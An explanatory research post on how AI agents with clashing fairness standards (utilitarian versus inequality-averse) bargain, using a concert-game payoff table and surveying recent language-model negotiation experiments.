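A flexible agent rarely ends up in deadlock, but a stubborn partner can take advantage of it. The working draft illustrates this with a simple procedure for the concert game. Each agent announces which welfare functions it accepts. If the lists overlap, the agents draw one of the shared functions at random and follow it. If not, each falls back on its own favourite. When A insists on the utilitarian function or accepts both, and B insists on the inequality-averse one or accepts both, the payoffs are:

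| | B insists | B accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **A accepts both** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

This is another game of Chicken. If B is flexible and accepts both standards, A gets 4 by insisting and 3 by being flexible. If B insists, A gets nothing by insisting and 2 by being flexible. A therefore does better by insisting only if B is more than twice as likely to be flexible as to insist, and the same ratio applies to B. In the equilibrium where both owners randomise, each insists a third of the time, so both insist and get nothing in one match out of nine.

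The tradeoff exists because the owners' interests conflict. If both cared only about matching, being flexible would have no downside. Stastny and colleagues argue that better-designed agents cannot escape the tradeoff. Suppose each agent plays its part in the equilibrium that favours its own side. A cannot then earn more than the 2 it would get under B's standard, because B is playing its part in B's equilibrium and A cannot gain by departing from that equilibrium alone. By the same argument, B cannot earn more than the 1 it would get under A's standard. A pair that does better than 2 and 1 must include an agent whose strategy leaves it open to exploitation.

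In practice, agents can fall far below that limit. In the concert game, A's harshest punishment for B is to keep picking Bach, which is also what A does when it insists on its own standard of fairness. The same is true of B and Stravinsky, so neither agent can tell whether the other is retaliating or disagrees about what is fair.

Repetition may also encourage agents to hold out. With a discount factor of 0.9, A would rather go without a payoff for six rounds and then have Bach forever than accept Stravinsky at once. B would wait just as long for Stravinsky. Torges makes the same point about developers who release successive versions of a system, since a failure now may be worth it if the other side gives in later.

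### Who should settle the standard

Torges doubts that future agents could always solve this problem, even if they reason better. Their training might already have fixed their standards. They would also have to choose a method for settling their differences, and since each method favours one side, they would face another bargaining problem, just as owners do when they choose a contract.

Torges thinks today's developers are in a better position because they know less. A developer that can't predict which standard will favour its own system has little reason to fight over the choice, but it can still see the value of avoiding conflict. Developers could agree on features of training, such as rewards and practice partners, or build a single system together. This argument weakens as developers learn how their systems perform against others, and an agreement can still favour one developer.

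Human bargaining gives some support to the idea that separate upbringing produces incompatible standards of fairness. Torges cites research on the ultimatum game, in which average offers from Western university students usually fell between 42% and 48% of the money, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Most studies also find that people cooperate less with players from other cultures than with players from their own. Torges considers this weak evidence, since distrust of strangers would also reduce cooperation.

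### Language-model negotiators

Experiments with language models have so far addressed this problem only indirectly. *FAIRGAME* (2025) had agents play the repeated Battle of the Sexes, an older name for Bach or Stravinsky. The agents mostly coordinated, but coordination fell sharply when an agent had a "selfish" personality. That is a conflict between selfishness and cooperation, whereas Stastny and colleagues' agents all had impartial standards. *VS-Bench* (2025) includes a version for models that process images, in which two players earn 2 and 1 if they meet on a red block and 1 and 2 if they meet on a blue one. Because that game is symmetric, the players could resolve their conflict by taking turns.

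The closest test is *Sharing the Road* (2026), in which language-model agents bargain over road space for autonomous and human-driven vehicles. Across 135 trials, the agents' objectives affected whether they reached an agreement and how they divided the road. Two aggressive agents could use the road very efficiently when they managed to agree, while fairness-oriented objectives may have made agreement easier by encouraging concessions. When only one side was fairness-oriented, the effect depended on which side it was. The same instruction to be fair could also lead to different demands depending on what the agents knew about traffic, because an agent could interpret fairness as making room for different safety needs instead of just giving up space.

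Models that concede easily may hide a conflict between standards of fairness. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models accepted most offers, people made concessions to be fair, and agents based on Bayesian statistics pushed hard for profit and often refused offers. The total gain could still look similar. An agent that accepts most offers will seldom cause a deadlock, but its owner gets worse terms.

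It is also unclear how stable a model's sense of fairness is. According to *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026), which reviews earlier work, fairness in language-model bargaining comes from pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) and is not guaranteed. It also links violations of fairness to prompts that push for maximum reward. Models pretrained on similar text might therefore start with similar standards that diverge as their owners adapt the models.

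None of these experiments had a utilitarian agent bargain with an egalitarian one. Researchers could test this directly in the asymmetric concert game by telling one model to maximise the total payoff and the other to help whoever gets less. They could then swap the models' roles and vary the wording of the prompts.
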